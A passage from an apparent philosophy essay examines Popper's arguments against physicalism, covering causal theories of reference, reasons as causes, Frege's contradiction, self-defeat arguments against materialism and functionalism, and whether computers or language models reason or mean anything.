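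Fodor's own theory doesn't need a trainer. Many things can cause a person to say "cat", including cats, pictures of cats and a meow behind a door. Fodor argues that pictures cause people to say "cat" only because cats do, while cats would still cause it if pictures didn't. The word refers to the cause on which the others depend. Applied to the machine, the theory implies that the neighbour's cat causes it to say "Mike" only because Mike does.

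However, it is hard to see why this would be true of the machine Popper describes, since it reacts to the neighbour's cat just as directly as to Mike. The image formed by the lens is also a problem. Suppose the machine recognises Mike from a single kind of image. If someone dyed Mike black, he would no longer trigger the word, but the old kind of image still would. If that kind of image stopped triggering the word, Mike would stop triggering it too. Mike's power to trigger the word therefore depends on the image's power, and not the other way round, so by Fodor's test, "Mike" refers to the image. If the machine recognises Mike from many kinds of image, there may be no single cause on which all the others depend. Fodor discussed this difficulty himself.

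Hilary Putnam also criticizes Fodor's theory in *A Theory of Reference*, a lecture that became part of his book *Renewing Philosophy*. He points out that no witch has ever caused anyone to say "witch", though the word has a meaning. His main objection is that what people call the cause of an event depends on their interests. When a pressure cooker with a stuck valve explodes, people say that the valve caused the explosion. They don't say that the absence of other holes in the pot caused it, although the pot wouldn't have exploded if it had been full of holes. Being interested in something requires being able to think about it, so Putnam concludes that Fodor's explanation of aboutness already relies on aboutness.

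Fodor could try counting every contributing factor as a cause. But the past behaviour of English speakers contributes whenever someone says "cat", because the word wouldn't exist without it. Putnam argues that the influence of cats on the word depends on this history, and that the history would still influence the word if the word meant something else. By Fodor's test, "cat" would then refer to the past behaviour of English speakers.

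Putnam's objection closely resembles Popper's, though Feser (2008), in *Some brief arguments for dualism, Part V*, thinks Putnam didn't know of the earlier version. Feser's version starts with someone flicking a light switch and runs through the sight of a cat to a dropped milk bottle and a cut ankle. He stresses that the causes and effects are objective, and that only the choice of a beginning and an end depends on us. He also thinks the objection can be avoided by accepting, with Aristotle, that natural things are in themselves directed towards certain ends. Putnam argues that human interests enter even into geologists' descriptions of rocks, and he doesn't infer from his objection that minds are non-physical.

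Roche and Sober's *Disjunction and Distality* gives some formal evidence that the two problems are hard to solve together. It examines eight causal theories that use only probabilities, along with 240 combinations of them. Some theories solve the disjunction problem and some solve the distality problem, but none solves both. One of the theories holds that a state B is about X exactly when Pr(B | X) = 1, that is, when X always produces the state. If Mike always triggers the machine and other ginger cats only sometimes do, this theory correctly rules out "Mike or some other ginger cat". But if Mike always triggers it by way of an image in the lens, then that image always triggers it too, and the theory doesn't distinguish Mike from the image. Roche and Sober's result doesn't cover theories like Dretske's later ones, which also appeal to functions.

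Feser concluded in 2011 that nobody had yet answered Popper, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no agreed way to pick out the right cause without presupposing meaning. This is a serious problem for physicalists, but it doesn't establish Popper's claim that a causal theory of naming is *impossible*. His argument doesn't exclude a theory that adds learning, function or patterns of dependence to the causal chain.

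Philosophers now have the same dispute about language models. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, collects three common reasons for denying that a chatbot's words mean anything: the words lack the right causal links to the world, the chatbot has no intention to communicate, and it doesn't follow conventions. Popper himself required convention and intention for naming. The causal reason is less convincing by itself, because models learn from text by people who have seen cats, so there is a causal route from cats to a model's word "cat". Some philosophers reply that each user along the route must *intend* to repeat the word, which makes the causal reason depend on intention too. Mallory concludes that chatbots' words are literally meaningless but that people treat them as meaningful in a kind of make-believe, from which they can still learn that Ouagadougou is the capital of Burkina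 Faso. Mallory limits this conclusion to the chatbots of the time and allows that later systems might have intentions. Newer models that plan and carry out long tasks make that possibility harder to dismiss, but Popper would ask whether they have intentions or only behave as if they did.

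## Noticing a contradiction: reasons as causes

In his third case, from the section of the 1953 paper headed "Interaction", Popper imagines telling an opponent, "Should this be your argument, then it is contradictory". He says this because he has realised that the opponent's theory is contradictory. When somebody says "Here is Mike", a causal theory can start from Mike, a cat, who may have caused the remark. Popper holds that no physical object caused his remark about the contradiction in that way.

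Suppose the secretary of a chess club reads its rules. The club must always have a chair, the chair must have served on the committee for five years, and nobody may serve on the committee for more than three. She sees that the club can't follow all these rules, picks up a pen and crosses one out.

Popper points out that he can realise that a theory is contradictory without seeing or hearing anyone's words, and that it doesn't matter whose theory it is. The secretary could have noticed the problem on the bus, going over the rules in her head, so the ink on the page doesn't play the part that the cat does. In his view, *realising* that the rules conflict is like *realising* that Mike the cat is here, and either can make a person act. Popper calls logical relationships such as consistency abstractions, and says that they can influence a mind just as a physical presence like Mike's can.

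Popper is right that a contradiction isn't a physical object in the room, but it doesn't follow that the secretary's act lacked physical causes. An astronomer who announces next year's eclipse isn't reacting to the eclipse itself, yet her announcement may still have all the physical causes it needs in her tables and her brain. A physicalist can likewise say that the secretary's brain had stored the rules and that these stored states caused the pen to move.

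Popper later gave a historical example that makes the physicalist's task harder. The German logician Gottlob Frege had finished writing his *Grundgesetze*, on the foundations of arithmetic, when a letter from Bertrand Russell led him to discover a contradiction in it. In *Materialism Criticized*, Popper stresses that the contradiction had been there for years, although nobody had it in mind and nobody's brain disposed him to agree that the book was inconsistent. The discovery shook Frege, who wrote that arithmetic was tottering. Popper distinguishes the physical world (World 1), the world of mental experience (World 2), and the abstract products of human minds (World 3), which include theories and their logical relations. On his account, the contradiction in World 3 affected Frege's mind, which in turn caused his hand to write those words.

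The example refutes the view that a contradiction exists only when somebody notices it, but it doesn't refute every form of physicalism. A hedge maze may have no path to its centre long before anyone walks it, and visitors who discover this may complain to the owner. The physicalist can say that Frege's axioms were similar, because anyone who worked through them correctly would reach a contradiction, as Russell did. Popper can then ask what "correctly" means in a purely physical world, as he does later in the same chapter.

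### First movers and chance

Popper concludes that people who act because they grasp an abstract relationship start physical chains "which have no sufficient physical causal antecedents". He calls such people "first movers". If he is right, all the earlier physical events together were not enough to make the secretary's pen move. That contradicts the causal completeness of the physical world, the thesis that physical events have only physical causes.

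This conclusion depends on an assumption Popper states near the start of the paper, that determinism misinterprets physics, even classical physics. He cites his 1950 article "Indeterminism in Quantum Physics and in Classical Physics". If determinism were true, the pen's movement would have sufficient physical causes and there would be no first movers. Popper thinks the only reason to deny that mental and physical states interact is a mistaken belief in determinism. The older objection, that things so different couldn't affect each other, relied on a theory of causation that he considers long superseded.

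But a physicalist can give up determinism and keep causal completeness. According to the usual interpretation of quantum physics, a radioactive atom decays at a particular moment without a sufficient cause, and few people suppose that a mind made it decay. The physicalist can say that physical conditions fix the *probability* of every event and that nothing else affects that probability.

Chance doesn't supply a reason either. If a random event in the secretary's brain had jerked her hand across the page, she would have crossed out the rule by luck.

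According to Frederick's *Popper and Free Will* (2010), Popper later argued that indeterminism is necessary but not sufficient for freedom. Mental events must also be able to interfere with physical laws, including statistical ones, much as electrical forces interfere with processes that Newton's mechanics would otherwise govern. Popper added that World 3 exercises "plastic control" over people, meaning that aims, theories and arguments guide their decisions without determining them.

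Frederick objects that this doesn't remove the element of chance. If an argument doesn't determine whether a person follows it, she might not have followed it in exactly the same circumstances, so it seems to be luck that she did. He tries to strengthen Popper's account with Popper's own theory of propensities, which treats probabilities as real tendencies in a situation. For example, when a man who wants to spend less thinks about his options, each consideration makes some decisions more likely and others less. He decides to telephone and cancel a subscription, though he might still misdial. Frederick thinks this explains why other people's free actions are fairly predictable, but not why they aren't random.

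Popper may not need a full theory of free will for the contradiction case. Suppose that noticing the conflict raises the probability that the secretary crosses out a rule from one in a hundred to nine in ten. Her reason has then made a difference, even though the outcome is still partly a matter of chance. But a physicalist who identifies the noticing with a brain event can say the same. To disagree, Popper has to claim that a probability calculated from the complete physical state of her brain would have been wrong. This is a claim about what happens in brains, and the 1953 paper contains no evidence for it.

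### An argument that there are no arguments

Popper has another way of attacking physicalism, which doesn't require any claim about brains. He says that physicalism and similar philosophies defeat themselves because their arguments establish, "unintentionally, of course", that there are no arguments. He gives this only a parenthesis, but it can be set out in steps:

1. If physicalism is true, a causal physical theory can account for everything people do with language.
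2. Such a theory can account only for expression and signalling.
3. So if physicalism is true, nobody ever argues.
4. Physicalists offer arguments for their view.
5. So if those arguments succeeded, they would show that they were not arguments.

The second step is Popper's thesis about the lower functions. Without it, the self-defeat argument poses no problem for a physicalist, who can say that a physical process may also be a valid inference, just as pushing a piece of wood across a board may also be checkmate. Because the argument relies on this thesis, it can't be used to support the thesis. It depends instead on the examples of the thermometer and the "Mike" machine, which showed much less than Popper needed.

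Popper's argument works better against epiphenomenalism, the view that physical events cause mental ones but mental events cause nothing. The Victorian biologist Thomas Huxley compared consciousness to a locomotive's steam whistle, which has no influence on the engine. In *Materialism Criticized*, Popper calls this view "suicidal" when applied to arguments, because it implies that weighing reasons never affects what anyone says or does. He grants that the view may still be true, though nobody could then take the arguments for it seriously. A physicalist who identifies mental events with brain events avoids this objection, because on her view weighing reasons does affect what people say and do.

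### The physicalist and the interactionist

Popper knew that the self-defeat argument needed more work. In 1932 the British biologist J. B. S. Haldane had written that if materialism was true, we couldn't know it, because the laws of chemistry, not the laws of logic, would determine our opinions. Popper replied in *Materialism Criticized* that a computer obeys the laws of physics and can still work in full accordance with logic. Haldane withdrew the argument in 1954. Popper thought he could repair it, and did so in an imaginary dialogue between a physicalist and an interactionist.

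The interactionist says that computers follow logic because human minds used a great deal of logical theory to design them that way. The physicalist answers that natural selection and schooling have done something similar for brains. The interactionist then asks whether computers and brains ever make mistakes, and the physicalist says that of course they do. The interactionist asks by what standard a logical mistake counts as a mistake.

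The physicalist suggests that the standards are whatever nearly all logicians are disposed to accept. But do logicians accept the principles because they are valid, or are the principles valid because logicians accept them? The first answer seems to admit an abstract standard, and the second would make an error valid if enough logicians accepted it. The physicalist next proposes to build a logical computer and define validity by its outputs, but the interactionist points out that the computer may break down.

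Finally, the physicalist proposes calling an inference valid if it is useful. Popper's interactionist answers that a valid inference passes on the truth of its premises, but not necessarily their usefulness. For example, the useless statement "1 = 1" follows validly from a highly informative theory. He defines an inference as valid if and only if no inference of the same form has true premises and a false conclusion.

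Popper thinks he has shown that materialism "has no right to claim that it can be supported by ...", since it makes the standards of argument look like an illusion. He doesn't think this refutes materialism.

The dialogue argues convincingly that neither the habits of logicians nor the output of a machine can define validity, because both can go wrong. Popper's argument that standards of logic also affect the physical world is weaker. He observes that two physically very different computers may follow the same logic, while a tiny physical difference may make one of them fail, and he infers that following logic is not a purely physical property. But the same pattern holds for roundness. A wooden wheel and a steel one can both be round, and a small dent can stop either from rolling smoothly, but nobody concludes from this that roundness acts on wheels from outside the physical world.

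The physicalist can therefore accept Popper's definition of validity while denying that validity causes anything. Brains that mostly reason validly do better than brains that don't, and physical processes in those brains cause the difference. This view may commit her to abstract truths about forms of argument, which the strictest physicalists reject. But it doesn't commit her to minds that interfere with physical processes, and it gives her no reason to think her own arguments are worthless.

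### Can a brain state justify a belief?

Popper left the argument as a dialogue, and later philosophers have tried to state its premises. Grygianiec (2016), in *Die popperschen Herausforderungen für den Materialismus*, reconstructs it as follows:

1. If materialism is true, every belief is a brain state.
2. Then every inference is a passage from one brain state to another under causal laws.
3. Then these states have their effects only because of their physical properties, and not because of what they mean.
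4. Then nothing about one belief can rationally justify another.
5. Then no belief is rationally justified, including the belief in materialism.

So either materialism is false or nobody can rationally justify it, though Grygianiec notes that someone could still accept it on faith. He also admits that the first two steps don't apply to non-reductive materialists, who don't identify each kind of mental state with a kind of brain state. Grygianiec's *Dwa argumenty przeciw materializmowi* (2014) gives an earlier version that leaves out the first step and starts with reasoning.

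A materialist should resist the third step, which contrasts a state's physical properties with its meaning and so assumes that meaning isn't physical. Grygianiec acknowledges that philosophers still dispute this. On a theory like Dretske's, the learning that gives a brain state its meaning can also make it produce certain further states. The belief that it's raining then leads to the belief that the washing will get wet partly because of what the first belief means. If this theory is right, the argument fails. But philosophers still have trouble specifying exactly what a state is about on such theories, so the materialist is relying on an unfinished theory.

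Few physicalists now defend the strict identity theory. In *Neopopperowski argument przeciw funkcjonalizmowi*, Pawłowski (2019) revises the argument to target functionalism, the more popular view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role. In a simplified example he takes from the philosopher Ned Block, pain is the state that skin injury causes and that leads to a cry of "ouch" and a gloomy mood, which in turn leads to a frown. Pawłowski replaces brain states with functional states and keeps the rest of the argument. He argues that if a belief has its effects only because of its functional role, its meaning plays no part in what a person infers, and no belief justifies another.

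Pawłowski considers a functionalist who says the causal steps run parallel to the logical ones. He replies that if nothing connects the two series, the view is no longer physicalism. If something does connect them, the functionalist has to explain how meaning could add anything to a process that already has sufficient causes.

The functionalist's best answer is that there is only one series. A state is the belief that all men are mortal partly because it combines with the belief that Socrates is a man to produce the belief that Socrates is mortal. Meaning is then part of the functional role, so Pawłowski can't set one against the other. This seems to me a better reply than the parallel series, but it also has to account for bad reasoning. If a man regularly concludes from a wet street that it has rained, that bad inference is part of the causal role of his beliefs too. The functionalist needs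 a standard for deciding which parts of the role fix the meaning and which are mistakes, and Popper's interactionist was asking for that standard.

### Computers and their designers

Feser (2012), in *Popper contra computationalism*, finds a narrower argument in the dialogue, against the theory that the mind is a kind of computer program. A calculator shows "2" after someone presses "1 + 1 =" because of its electronics, and it would do so even if people used those symbols to ask a question unrelated to arithmetic. On Feser's reading, the logic in a computer comes from its designers and users, just as the meaning of ink marks comes from writers and readers. Comparing the brain to a computer would therefore explain human reasoning by something that already depends on it.

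Feser connects this with an argument by John Searle. Computation is manipulating symbols according to rules, but "symbol" is not a concept in physics, so a physical object computes only because an observer treats it as computing. It would follow that the brain can't be a computer in its own right.

Miłkowski's general reply to such critics, in *Objections to Computationalism. A Short Survey*, is that practically all the popular objections misread the claim that brains process information. Feser's argument also has a good specific answer. People can decide to read a calculator's "2" as "no", but they can't make a brick add by deciding to treat it as a calculator. A calculator's parts respond to each new sum in an orderly way, and would do so even if everyone forgot what the symbols meant. Observers supply the meaning of the symbols, but not that organisation. Feser's argument therefore doesn't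 remove computation from the physical world, and the dispute is still about meaning, as it was after the "Mike" case.

The appeal to designers has also become harder to apply. In December 2026 an internal research model at the AI company Anthropic disproved the invariant subspace conjecture. The conjecture was that every bounded linear operator, a kind of rule for moving the points of an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, maps some smaller closed subspace, apart from the zero point, into itself. The model constructed an operator that doesn't. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) reports that the proof passed three proof checkers and conflicts with two preprints from 2023. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument, but the model's designers had not supplied it. Popper could still say that people designed the checkers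 and wrote the mathematics that models learn from. That helps to explain how a machine can produce valid arguments, but a mathematician who now rejects one of those preprints isn't responding to another person's argument relayed by a machine, as she would be on the telephone. Whether the model grasped the contradiction between its result and the conjecture remains an open question. By Popper's definition, the validity of an inference depends on its form and not on who or what produced it, and a checker can pass a proof without understanding it.
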